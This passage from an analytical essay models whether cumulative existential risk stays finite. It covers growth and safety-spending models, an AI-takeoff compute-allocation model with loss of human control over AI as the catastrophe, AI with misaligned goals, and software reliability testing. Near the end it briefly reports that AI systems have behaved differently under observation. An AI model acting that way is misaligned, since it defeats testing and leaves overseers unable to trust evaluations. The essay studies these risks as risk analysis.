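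Few real safeguards fit either case exactly. Treaties, institutions and safety research may improve even if other technology pauses, but vaccines and disease detection depend on the same biology that makes engineered pathogens possible. A general pause therefore helps less, and can do harm, the more safety depends on the research it stops.

### How slowly technology can grow

When a planner responds to technology by spending on safety, growth does not have to be exponential. Suppose that potential output A grows only like t^k, and return to Trammell and Aschenbrenner's hazard function, which is a power law in the share of output consumed. For γ above 1, the hazard is again proportional to C^(1 − γ) in the long run, and C to A raised to the power (η − α)/(η + γ − 1), so the hazard falls like t raised to the power

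−k(η − α)(γ − 1)/(η + γ − 1)

X is finite only if this exponent is below −1, which requires

k > (η + γ − 1)/((η − α)(γ − 1))

With α = 1, η = 2 and γ = 1.5, the threshold is 2.5/0.5 = 5, so potential output must grow faster than t⁵ for cumulative hazard to stay finite. The December 2024 version of the paper has α − η in place of η − α, which would make the threshold −5. Even stagnant technology would meet that threshold, but the same paper proves that stagnation makes eventual catastrophe certain.

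If safeguards fail independently, the hazard falls exponentially in the ratio of safety to consumption, and the threshold is lower. With the same method, the hazard falls like t^(−k(γ − 1)), apart from logarithmic factors, and the condition for a finite cumulative hazard becomes k > 1/(γ − 1).

| γ | Power law in the share consumed | Exponential in the ratio of safety to consumption |
|---|---|---|
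| 1.1 | k > 21 | k > 10 |
| 1.5 | k > 5 | k > 2 |
| 2 | k > 3 | k > 1 |

Growth like t⁵ has an annual rate of 5/t, which falls to 2% in year 250 and 0.5% in year 1,000. Physics may not allow even this growth forever. If the speed of light limits potential output to growth like t³, X can be finite only if γ is above 2 under the power law, or above 4/3 under the exponential function. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's central value of 1.5 lies between these thresholds, so whether X can be finite in that case depends on which function is right.

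### Risk from the advance itself

In all of these models, danger comes from having a technology, but it may instead come from developing one. *Life and Growth* (Jones, 2016) compares growth to Russian roulette, because almost every new idea is beneficial but each has a tiny chance of causing massive loss of life. The paper considers whether a society should at some point decide that it consumes enough and stop growing.

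In the simplest version, each proportional advance in technology carries the same risk, so

h = πȦ/A

where π is a positive constant. Adding this up from today's level A₀ to a final level A₁ gives

X = π ln(A₁/A₀)

If π is 0.01, each doubling of technology adds about 0.007 to X. A society that stops after ten doublings has a 93% chance of lasting forever, provided it faces no other hazard. If technology keeps doubling forever, X is infinite and the chance is zero. This is true even if each doubling takes longer than the last, as when A = 1 + t and the hazard is π/(1 + t).

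Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk, as opposed to the state risk of remaining at a given level of technology. Transition risk reverses the conclusion about stagnation, because in the roulette model X is finite only if technology stops advancing or approaches a finite limit.

Would a planner choose to stop? Clancy, in *When technology goes bad*, explains that it depends on how quickly people tire of having more. Using the utility function from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, and assuming that society spends nothing on safety, the condition is easy to derive. A further 1% advance raises consumption forever, which is worth C^(1 − γ)/(100ρ). It also carries a π/100 chance of destroying a future worth u(C)/ρ. The planner stops when the two are equal:

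C^(1 − γ) = πu(C)

The discount rate cancels because the gain and the loss both last forever. The table starts from a potential output of about 9, today's value in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, with π at 0.01 and growth at 2% until the planner stops.

| γ | When the planner stops | Technology at that point | S∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | never | grows without limit | 0 |
| 1 | after 4,900 years | about 10⁴² times today's | 38% |
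| 1.5 | after 280 years | 290 times today's | 94% |
| 2 | after 120 years | 11 times today's | 98% |

Permanent survival again depends on whether the value people place on extra consumption falls quickly enough as they get richer. But a rich society in this model protects itself by giving up further progress, whereas in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model it keeps advancing and spends a larger share of its output on safety.

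The roulette model also assumes that every doubling is equally dangerous. If each doubling is instead 10% less dangerous than the last, the risks form a geometric series, and even endless growth adds only 0.07 to X. Whether society has to stop therefore depends on how the danger of new ideas changes as technology advances, which the model does not determine.

### The effect of speed

Trammell and Aschenbrenner generalize the roulette model by making the hazard proportional to Ȧ^ζ, where Ȧ is the speed of progress and the exponent ζ determines how strongly that speed affects the hazard. The time spent on each unit of technology is 1/Ȧ, so the risk per unit is proportional to Ȧ^(ζ − 1). The next table is based on the assumption that one doubling of technology adds 0.01 to X when growth is 2% a year.

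| Growth during the doubling | ζ = 0 | ζ = 1 | ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 2% a year | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 4% a year | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

When ζ = 0, all risk is state risk, and faster progress is safer. When ζ = 1, as in Jones's model, two experiments carry the same total risk whether they run together or one after the other, so speed has no effect. When ζ is above 1, running them together is more dangerous, perhaps because a society can't learn from one before starting the next.

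When ζ exceeds 1, slowing technological growth can permit survival without stopping it completely. If the hazard is c(Ȧ/A)², where c is a positive constant, steady growth keeps the hazard constant, so X is infinite. If technology instead grows like (1 + t)^k, the hazard is ck²/(1 + t)² and X is ck². Technology still advances without limit, but civilization has a chance of lasting forever.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a brief acceleration lowers X as long as ζ is below a threshold. The threshold is 1 before their planner begins safety spending and 1 + η/(γ − 1) afterward, which is 5 in their simulation. It is higher once spending begins because faster progress makes the planner more cautious, and because one sacrifice of consumption can reduce the risk of several experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases, for example, covers every laboratory in a city, whereas each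 laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their function exaggerates the advantage of such shared protection, so the threshold of 5 is not a general result.

Civilization probably faces both state risk and transition risk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* includes both in its model of AI development. If ζ is above 1 for the transition risk, an intermediate growth rate is safest. Suppose that state risk is 0.01% a year and transition risk is the square of the growth rate, or 0.04% a year at 2% growth. A doubling of technology then adds 0.017 to X at either 0.5% or 2% growth, but only 0.014 at 1%, which is the minimum. More generally, the December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* says, in a passage that 2PM quotes, that transition risk can make the risk-minimizing growth rate finite, but that any state risk keeps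 it above zero.

A speed that minimizes the risk of each doubling does not necessarily make X finite. Suppose every doubling carries at least some fixed risk and the state hazard is positive at every level. State risk then accumulates forever if technology stops or approaches a limit, and transition risk accumulates forever if technology advances without limit. No choice of speed gives any chance of permanent survival, so safety spending or better technology has to make the dangers themselves shrink. If technology keeps advancing, both the risk per doubling and the state hazard have to fall fast enough that the first has a finite sum over all doublings and the second has a finite total over time.

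## Numerical AI scenarios over a limited period

The growth models cover centuries, while recent models of advanced AI give numerical values for the hazard over a much shorter period, sometimes only a year or two. A period with a 75% risk of catastrophe adds log 4, or 1.39, to X, so S∞ can't exceed 25% whatever happens later. A low risk over the same period puts no lower limit on S∞, because S∞ also depends on the hazard afterwards.

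### Safety knowledge as a stock

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI lab that divides its computing power among paying customers, research that makes its AI more capable, and safety research. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

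Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, K (S in the paper), which lowers the hazard from every later system. The hazard rate is

h = U exp(−K)

where U is the unprotected hazard, meaning the hazard with no safety knowledge at all. U rises with capability and includes both state risk and transition risk. This is the exponential response, applied to a stock instead of a yearly budget. The stock grows at the rate

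dK/dt = a(½ + ½√(w/0.05))

where w is the share of compute given to safety and a is 0.086 a month. Half of the learning at the usual 5% share needs no dedicated compute, because the lab learns something from the systems it already runs. The other half has diminishing returns. If capability stays fixed, the hazard halves every eight months at the 5% share and every 2.9 months with all compute on safety, so 20 times as much compute makes learning only 2.7 times as fast. Because learning depends on the share and not the amount, it doesn't speed up as the lab's total compute grows.

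At full speed, the lab gives half its compute to capability research and 5% to safety. The takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% probability of catastrophe. Three quarters of the cumulative hazard comes in the last three months, when capability rises fastest.

Gan asks whether a regulator could cap the hazard at 4.9% a month without delaying any stage of development by more than a year. The final system's unprotected state risk is about 57 times the cap, so safety knowledge has to halve it 5.8 times. This takes 17.2 months with all compute devoted to safety, and the regulator has 30 months in total. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can meet both limits.

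One policy that can meet them starts by putting all compute into safety research for a year. The lab's compute quadruples during that year, so the lab can then repeat the full-speed path using an eighth of its compute instead of half, and put the rest into safety. The lab serves no customers for the whole 30 months. This policy works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. The probability of catastrophe is 8% at that threshold and 2% at the assumed productivity.

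A monthly cap by itself does little to limit cumulative hazard. A hazard of 4.9% a month for 30 months adds up to a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly higher than at full speed. In one of Gan's simulations, slowing down just enough to obey the cap raises a lab's risk from 75% to 95%, because the lab stays exposed for so long. Safety research in this simulation is only a quarter as productive, and Gan rescales the hazards so that full speed still carries a 75% risk.

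### Where the numbers come from

These figures all rest on judgment rather than measurement. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, supplied the 18 months and the 75%, and judged that a regime of outside risk assessors would lower the risk to about 40%. Gan treated that regime as a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual share, and solved for the value of *a* that would produce 40%. The halving times of eight and 2.9 months therefore depend on two opinions about probabilities and an assumption about how to connect them. If the estimate of the lowered risk had been 60% instead of 40%, the same calculation would give halving times of about 19 and 7 months.

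Other estimates of the risk are much lower. Gan cites a 25% estimate for AI takeover by 2100 from Samotsvety Forecasting, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10%. His productivity thresholds of 57% and 69% stay the same at these lower risks, but only because he lowers the cap along with the hazard and assumes a pause still removes the same proportion of the hazard.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan's companion study, uses the same model to examine whether compute for extra safety research should come from customers or from capability research. In the main comparison, taking it from capability research removes about 25% more hazard per unit, because slower development gives safety knowledge more time to build up. But this also delays the finished AI and the services it would provide. The study concludes that customers are the better source if they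 would receive more than 63.5% of all compute after the takeoff, and that capability research should contribute if they would receive less.

The returns to extra safety compute are modest. Doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by about a fifth. In the main comparison, customers give up about two months' worth of average services during the takeoff, which frees enough compute for a constant safety share of 14.8%. By the formula above, nearly tripling the share speeds up learning by 36%. Using more of that compute early is better, because knowledge gained early protects against more of the total hazard. A plan that does this lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk at full speed is lower. In both cases, it cuts cumulative hazard roughly in half.

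In the growth models, the optimal timing tends to be the opposite, with safety's share rising as society gets richer. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* attributes the difference partly to its assumption that danger ends with the takeoff. A planner who expected the hazard to continue would have more reason to save some of the safety effort for later.

### Hazard that rises with consumption

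Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, study what happens after AI has taken over society's main decisions. They expect consumption to grow by perhaps 20 to 30% a year. In one of their scenarios, the AI's goals ignore the dangers that growth creates, so nobody spends anything on safety. They give two functions for the hazard:

h = c log C

h = h_max(1 − exp(−k(C − 1)))

Here c, k and h_max are positive constants, and C is consumption as a multiple of the subsistence level, so people at C = 1 have just enough to live on.

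If consumption starts at subsistence and grows at a steady rate g, the logarithmic function gives a hazard of cgt at time t. The probability of surviving to time t is exp(−cgt²/2), and life expectancy is √(π/(2cg)). With c = 0.001, life expectancy is 177 years at 5% growth and 72 years at 30%. Under the bounded function, the hazard approaches h_max. Cumulative hazard is infinite under both functions.

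Stopping growth would not make X finite, because any constant level of consumption above subsistence leaves a constant hazard. When C is close to 1, both functions are roughly proportional to C − 1. X is therefore finite only if consumption falls back toward subsistence so quickly that total future consumption above that level is finite. This result depends on there being no safety spending. If the AI could correct its goals, Growiec and Prettner expect that it would take the hazard into account and reduce it.

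X can be finite in the other scenarios, where the danger comes at one or two moments. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the AI has the wrong goals from the start and causes extinction immediately. If its goals are right at first, there is a 10% chance that they go wrong later and nobody can correct them, which causes extinction after 50 years. S∞ is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and X is 0.21. If the AI's goals are right and stay right, X is zero. These figures leave out all other dangers, including any constant background hazard.

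The scenarios are judged by discounted welfare, which can rank futures very differently from S∞, the probability of surviving forever. A planner with γ = 1.5 and a 3% discount rate, who expects AI to raise growth to 30% a year, would accept AI whose hazard levels off at 0.008% a year, even though extinction is then eventually certain. The largest one-time risk this planner would accept is 0.28%, so they would reject AI with a 1% risk at the start and none afterwards, even though it would leave a 99% chance of surviving forever.

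### Extending the scenario beyond the takeoff

Gan's probabilities of 75% and 8% include only the hazard before the takeoff ends. He assumes that the danger then stops, perhaps because an AI still under human control can help make its successors safe. In an appendix, he also considers state risk that continues while safety knowledge keeps growing, and the total of this risk is finite. But he scales down the other hazards so that the overall risk at full speed is still 75%. The following calculations, which are not Gan's, keep his original hazards and let them continue after the takeoff.

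Suppose that capability stops rising when the takeoff ends, so that only state risk remains. If the hazard at that point is h₁ and safety knowledge grows by a fixed amount m each month, the hazard t months later is h₁ exp(−mt), which adds up to h₁/m over all future time. A hazard of 1% a month that halves every 2.9 months adds about 0.04 to X. If safety work still gets only its usual 5% of compute, the hazard halves every eight months and adds 0.12.

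But the hazard at the end of the takeoff may be far higher than 1%. After a full-speed takeoff, the state risk in Gan's scenario is 60% a month. The table shows what happens if all the remaining state risk continues and safety research returns to its 5% share.

| Policy | Catastrophe during the takeoff | Catastrophe at any time |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | 99.98% |
| A year of safety research first, productivity 69% of assumed | 8% | 39% |
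| A year of safety research first, productivity as assumed | 2% | 5% |

X is finite in every row. But at full speed, 6.9 of its 8.3 total comes after the period the scenario covers, so the assumption that danger ends with the takeoff matters more than the 75%.

If the lab closes its safety program after the takeoff, X can still be finite, because the model assumes that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute. A hazard that starts at 1% a month would then add 0.23 to X. If that learning stops too, the hazard would stay at 1% a month forever, so X would be infinite and half of the surviving civilizations would perish every 5.8 years.

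Continued research isn't enough if old knowledge loses its value. Gan considers this possibility, but in his model knowledge fades only while capability advances. Suppose instead that 1% of the stock becomes obsolete every month, even when capability has stopped:

dK/dt = m − 0.01K

The stock then levels off at 100m, where new knowledge only replaces what is lost. The hazard stops falling, so X is infinite and S∞ is zero, whether 5% or all of compute goes to safety. With 5%, the hazard settles at about 0.6% a year, and life expectancy from then on is about 160 years. With all compute on safety, life expectancy is about 500 million years.

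Safety knowledge, K, can also grow forever without keeping X finite. If discoveries become harder to make, K might grow only like the logarithm of time. As with logarithmic spending, X is then finite only if the hazard falls by more than half whenever the elapsed time doubles.

These results assume that capability stops growing. During the takeoff, the unprotected state risk rises about 1,200-fold in 18 months, doubling every 1.8 months on average. Even with all of the lab's compute, safety research can halve the hazard only every 2.9 months. If capability kept raising the hazard at the takeoff's pace, no amount of safety research in this model could keep X finite.

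Whether X is finite can therefore depend on whether safety knowledge lasts, but it would be very hard to tell whether it does by watching the takeoff. If 1% of the knowledge became obsolete every month, the hazard at the end of a full-speed takeoff would be only 14% higher than if all of it lasted, and, as Gan points out, nobody has yet measured how much safety research lowers the hazard at all.

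## Estimates of how risk responds to safety effort

There seems to be only one published attempt to calibrate how existential risk as a whole responds to safety spending, and it rests on a judgment about what a particular package of spending would achieve. Software engineers have much better data, because programs fail often enough for people to count the failures. Both kinds of evidence cover only a limited range of effort, so neither can show whether the cumulative hazard is finite.

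### The calibration of η

The judgment comes from *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, in which Shulman and Thornley list measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that the US government could fund for less than $400 billion over a decade. They expect these measures to lower the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, from about 1.85%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use these numbers in an appendix to estimate η, the exponent on consumption's share of output in their planner model.

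Removing 0.1 points from 1.85% leaves 94.6% of the risk. World consumption is about $72.5 trillion a year. If it grows at 2% and the interest rate is 5%, a decade of it is worth $626 trillion today, so $400 billion is 0.064% of the total. Giving that up lowers the share consumed from 1 to 0.99936, and the hazard is proportional to that share raised to the power η. Therefore

0.99936^η < 0.946, so η > ln(0.946)/ln(0.99936) ≈ 87

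Their simulation uses η = 2. If η were 87 at every budget, giving up 1% of consumption would remove 58% of the hazard, and giving up 10% would leave about 0.01% of it. With the simulation's other values unchanged, the hazard would eventually fall by 0.98% a year instead of 0.4%.

Shulman and Thornley support the 0.1-point figure with a thought experiment rather than a measurement. They ask the reader to imagine an enormous number of worlds like ours in 2025, and claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar and consider 0.5 points a better estimate, which would raise η to about 490. Their itemized costs also add up to only $319.6 billion, which would put η at 109 even with a benefit of 0.1 points.

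The 1.85% is also a judgment. Shulman and Thornley combine Ord's estimates for the next century (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war) and assume that every decade is equally risky. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and humanity might recover from one. Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at only 0.1% a century. Trammell and Aschenbrenner still apply the 5.4% cut to existential risk. They say they are agnostic about the size of the risk and rely only on the proportional cut. But Shulman and Thornley made their judgment in percentage points, so the proportion depends on the baseline.

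More than nine tenths of the itemized spending goes to biological threats, and AI gets at most $10 billion although it accounts for over half of the assumed risk. The calibration therefore describes the returns to this particular mix of spending, and a different mix could have quite different returns.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that the exercise doesn't show whether η is constant in general, but they claim it proves diminishing returns over at least some range. The package would use 0.064% of consumption to remove 5.4% of the hazard, about 85 times its proportional share, and returns that high can't continue because spending can't remove more than 100% of the hazard. They say this conclusion would hold even if the estimate were off by three orders of magnitude, but by their own numbers it holds only if the error is less than about 85-fold.

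### One slope and several tails

A single estimate can fix one parameter in any of these formulas. Suppose, for illustration, that the world already spends $400 billion a decade on safety and that the package doubles this. Under the power-law response, 2^(−β) must equal 0.946, so β is 0.08. Under the exponential response, b·s₀ must be 0.056. The table shows how much of today's hazard remains at larger budgets, and includes Trammell and Aschenbrenner's function with the same slope.

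| Safety spending over a decade | Power law in spending, β = 0.08 | Exponential in spending, b·s₀ = 0.056 | Power law in the share consumed, η = 87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| $800 billion | 94.6% | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| 1% of world consumption | 80% | 44% | 44% |
| 10% of world consumption | 67% | 0.02% | 0.01% |

When safety spending is 10% of world consumption, the power law in spending leaves thousands of times as much hazard as the exponential. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's function stays close to the exponential because, when the share q spent on safety is small, (1 − q)^η is nearly exp(−ηq).

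The two responses differ just as much in what they imply for permanent survival. Under the power law with α = 1, S∞ is zero on every affordable path. Under the exponential, it is 41% if today's hazard is 0.1% a year and both spending and technology grow at 2%.

The value of β also depends on how much the world already spends, which nobody knows, so the same judgment about the package can put β on either side of the threshold of 1. If the base is only the $100 million a year that Ord counted as explicit spending on existential risk ($1 billion over a decade), the package multiplies spending by about 400 and β is 0.009. But if the cost of regulation counts too, the total could run to trillions. If the base is above about $7 trillion a decade, or 1.1% of world consumption, an extra $400 billion is such a small percentage increase that β is above 1.

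Nor do these formulas exhaust the possibilities. Suppose that every danger responds exponentially to spending, but some respond much more readily than others. Let today's hazard be spread over values of b according to a gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions for positive quantities, with shape ν and rate r. If Δs is the spending added to today's budget, the fraction of the total hazard that remains is the average of exp(−bΔs), which works out as

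(1 + Δs/r)^(−ν)

This becomes a power law at large budgets, even though every danger in it follows an exponential. Spending removes the responsive dangers early, and those that remain are increasingly the stubborn ones. With ν = 1 and the same 5.4% cut, spending 10% of world consumption would leave 10% of the hazard, compared with 67% and 0.02% under the pure formulas. (If the list of dangers is finite, the total eventually goes back to falling exponentially, at the pace of the least responsive one.)

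A second estimate at a much larger budget would distinguish the power law from the exponential, if anyone could obtain one. With safety spending at 1% of world consumption, a hazard that began at 0.1% a year would be 0.08% under the power law and 0.044% under the exponential. At those rates, the average wait for a catastrophe that can happen only once would be about 1,250 years and 2,260 years, respectively.

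### Failure rates in software

Programs fail often, and developers record the failures. They run a program until it fails, repair the fault and continue, and the failure rate usually falls. Software reliability growth models describe this process with a curve m(t), the expected number of failures by time t. The slope of m(t) is the failure rate, and the limit of m(t) as t grows is the expected total number of failures. If testing time stands for accumulated safety effort, that limit corresponds to the cumulative hazard X.

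In the Goel–Okumoto model, the expected total number of failures is finite. *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) lists the model's assumptions, which include a constant failure rate for each fault and instant, perfect repairs. If the program starts with an expected N faults and testing finds each at rate c, failures arrive at rate c(N − m), where m is the expected number found so far. Solving dm/dt = c(N − m) with m(0) = 0 gives m(t) = N(1 − exp(−ct)), so the failure rate falls exponentially with testing time.

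The expected number of failures still to come is N exp(−ct), and the chance that the program never fails again is exp(−N exp(−ct)), just as S∞ is exp(−X). If a program began with 100 expected faults and testing should have found 95% of them, five failures are still expected, and the chance that it never fails again is exp(−5), or about 0.7%.

Duane's model is a power law, and the Musa–Okumoto model is logarithmic. In both, the expected total number of failures is infinite, which suits software in which repairs keep introducing new faults. The failure rate falls like 1/t in the Musa–Okumoto model, which is the borderline case for convergence. It falls more slowly in Duane's model because the exponent d lies between 0 and 1 when reliability is improving.

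Mičko, Chren and Rossi fitted nine models to 88 projects with about 384,000 reported defects in *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software* (2022). The next table gives the average R² for four of the models. R² is the share of the variation in the cumulative defect counts that the fitted curve accounts for. K, N, c and d are constants fitted to each project.

| Model | Expected failures by time t | Failure rate in the long run | Expected total | Average R² |
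|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic | N(ct)^d/(1 + (ct)^d) | falls like t^(−1−d) | finite | 0.979 |
| Duane | Kt^d | falls like t^(d−1) | infinite | 0.963 |
| Goel–Okumoto | N(1 − exp(−ct)) | falls exponentially | finite | 0.935 |
| Musa–Okumoto | K ln(1 + ct) | falls like 1/t | infinite | 0.931 |

By this measure, Duane's power law fits significantly better than the Goel–Okumoto exponential, although both have two parameters. The log-logistic model fits best of the nine, and it has a power-law tail but a finite total. So even firm evidence that failure rates follow a power law would not show whether the total is finite, because that depends on the exponent.

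The nine models' fits are also too similar to be strong evidence for any one model. Cumulative counts can only rise, so almost any smooth rising curve fits them well. Mičko and colleagues compared the models using the Akaike information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters, and found no significant differences.

A model that fits past failures well may still predict later ones poorly. Mičko and colleagues cite a study of five projects by Rahmani and colleagues in which the Weibull model, which also has a finite total, had the best fit but the worst predictions. *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (2016) treats prediction as the most important test of a model. It estimates each model from the early part of a failure record and compares the forecasts with the rest. But this test covers only the period on record, and whether the total is finite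 or infinite depends on what happens after that.

The Musa–Okumoto model also shows why the unit of effort matters. If m faults have come to light, the failure rate in that model is

Kc exp(−m/K)

so it falls exponentially with the number of faults found but only like 1/t with testing time, because each remaining fault takes longer to find than the one before. Someone who believes that every safety discovery cuts risk by the same proportion has an exponential response to discoveries. Whether this is also an exponential response to money depends on how quickly discoveries become more expensive.

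Software failures repeat, which seriously weakens the analogy with existential risk. Each failure reveals a fault, and repairing it lowers the failure rate. Civilization can't repair anything after an existential catastrophe, so it has to learn from theory, near misses and smaller disasters, and nobody knows how closely the rates of such events follow the rate of existential catastrophes. No existential catastrophe has occurred at any level of safety spending so far, so the historical record can't be used to fit a curve.

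A finite total in the Goel–Okumoto model also requires that the program stay the same. Mičko and colleagues point out that developers add new code throughout testing and introduce faults as they repair old ones. A civilization whose technology keeps advancing is more like a program that keeps growing.

### What testing can verify

Even where failures repeat, very low failure rates are extremely hard to verify. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a flight control system that must have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. At that limit, failures would be about 10 billion hours apart on average, so seeing one would take about 1.14 million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

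Reliability growth models are meant to provide a shortcut by letting developers estimate how fast failures decline and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. In one, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% with one bug removed to 0.08% with six removed, and the logarithm of the failure rate fell roughly in a straight line. If that trend continued, the program would meet the flight control standard after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing. Across the six programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, assuming the trend continues.

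Redundancy is another possible shortcut. Independent safeguards are the main reason to expect an exponential response, but Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can establish independence at such low failure rates. For example, suppose two separately written programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. A shared flaw that caused both to fail together once in 100 million hours would make joint failure about 100 times as likely, but it would take an average of 11,400 years of testing to appear.

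Littlewood and Strigini (1993) similarly argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the reliability demanded of software in critical roles is often near or beyond the limit of what engineers can achieve, and even more often beyond what they can demonstrate. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 also accepts that testing can hardly ever demonstrate such reliability.

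Ashmore (2014), however, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Butler and Finelli themselves calculate that a system that receives one input a month could complete the necessary tests in 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. We can't test a civilization this way, because we can't run it that fast or run 10,000 copies of it.

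Survival alone is therefore weak evidence about a small hazard. If the hazard is 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving a century is 90%, and if safety spending has halved the hazard, the chance is 95%. A century of survival is only 1.05 times as likely under the lower hazard, and it would take about 4,600 years of survival for that ratio to reach ten.

AI systems seem easier to test, because developers can run many copies quickly. If n independent trials produce no failure, developers can be 95% confident that the failure rate per trial is below about 3/n. After a million trials without a failure, that limit is about three in a million, which still allows up to about 3,000 failures a year in a system that handles a billion tasks a year. The trials also have to resemble real use, and Shulman and Thornley cite cases in which AI systems behaved differently under observation.

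Failure rates in such trials are also a different quantity from the hazard of catastrophe, and Gan notes that nobody has measured how that hazard responds to safety research. He cites Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who argues that safety researchers can achieve much more with current models than they could a few years earlier. Gan considers this a reason for optimism, but not a number that a regulator could use. Even a precise curve of AI failures against safety effort would stop at the lowest rate the trials could detect, and whether X converges depends on what happens below that rate.

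### Averaging over uncertain exponents

Anyone who wants a probability of permanent survival therefore has to average over responses they cannot rule out. The expected value of S∞ is the average of its values in the different cases, weighted by their probabilities. If there is a 30% chance of a path with 95% survival and a 70% chance that the cumulative hazard diverges, the expected value is

0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 0 = 28.5%

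Averaging the exponents instead can give a very different answer. Suppose that spending and technology both grow at 2%, α is 1, and the hazard starts at 0.1% a year. If β has a 30% chance of being 2 and a 70% chance of being 0.9, the expected S∞ is 28.5%, as above. The average β is 1.23, which would give an S∞ of 80%. If the pessimistic value is 0.5 instead of 0.9, the expected S∞ is still 28.5%, but the average β is 0.95, which would make S∞ zero. Averaging X doesn't work either, because any chance of an infinite X makes the average infinite.

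Expected S∞ can't exceed the probability that X is finite. In the 30% example, halving the hazard at every date would raise expected S∞ only from 28.5% to 29.3%, because the diverging case would still diverge. Raising the probability of the convergent case from 30% to 31% would raise it slightly more. The result is similar with a continuous spread of beliefs. If β is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, with the other values unchanged, X has a 50% chance of being finite and expected S∞ is 41%.

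Uncertainty about a single danger's b is different from a mixture of dangers with different values of b, although the formulas look the same. If society faces many dangers whose values of b follow a gamma distribution, their total hazard falls like a power law in spending, and X may be infinite. If there is one danger and society has a gamma-distributed belief about its b, the expected hazard at each budget follows the same power law. But if spending keeps growing exponentially, every possible positive b gives a finite X, so the expected S∞ is positive.

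Uncertainty can also make a constant hazard appear to decline. Suppose that the hazard is a constant λ that nobody knows, and that beliefs about λ follow a gamma distribution with shape ν and rate r, so that the average is ν/r. Averaging exp(−λt) over those beliefs gives the probability of survival to time t:

S(t) = (1 + t/r)^(−ν)

The average hazard among civilizations that survive to time t is therefore ν/(r + t), which falls like 1/t. Each civilization's hazard stays the same, but civilizations with high hazards tend to perish early, so the survivors are increasingly those that had low hazards from the start.

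With ν = 1 and r = 1,000 years, the average hazard starts at 0.1% a year.

| Year | Survival, hazard known to be 0.1% | Survival, hazard uncertain | Average hazard among survivors, hazard uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0.1% a year |
| 1,000 | 37% | 50% | 0.05% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 22,000 | 9% | 0.009% |
| Forever | 0 | 0 | approaches zero |

Uncertainty greatly improves the chance of surviving 10,000 years, because some of the possible hazards are very low. S∞ is still zero, since a gamma distribution gives no weight to a hazard of exactly zero. Assigning a 10% probability to a zero hazard and spreading the other 90% over the same gamma distribution raises S∞ to 10%. Civilizations that reach year 10,000 would then be right to assign a 55% probability to a zero hazard, even if none of them had done anything to become safer.
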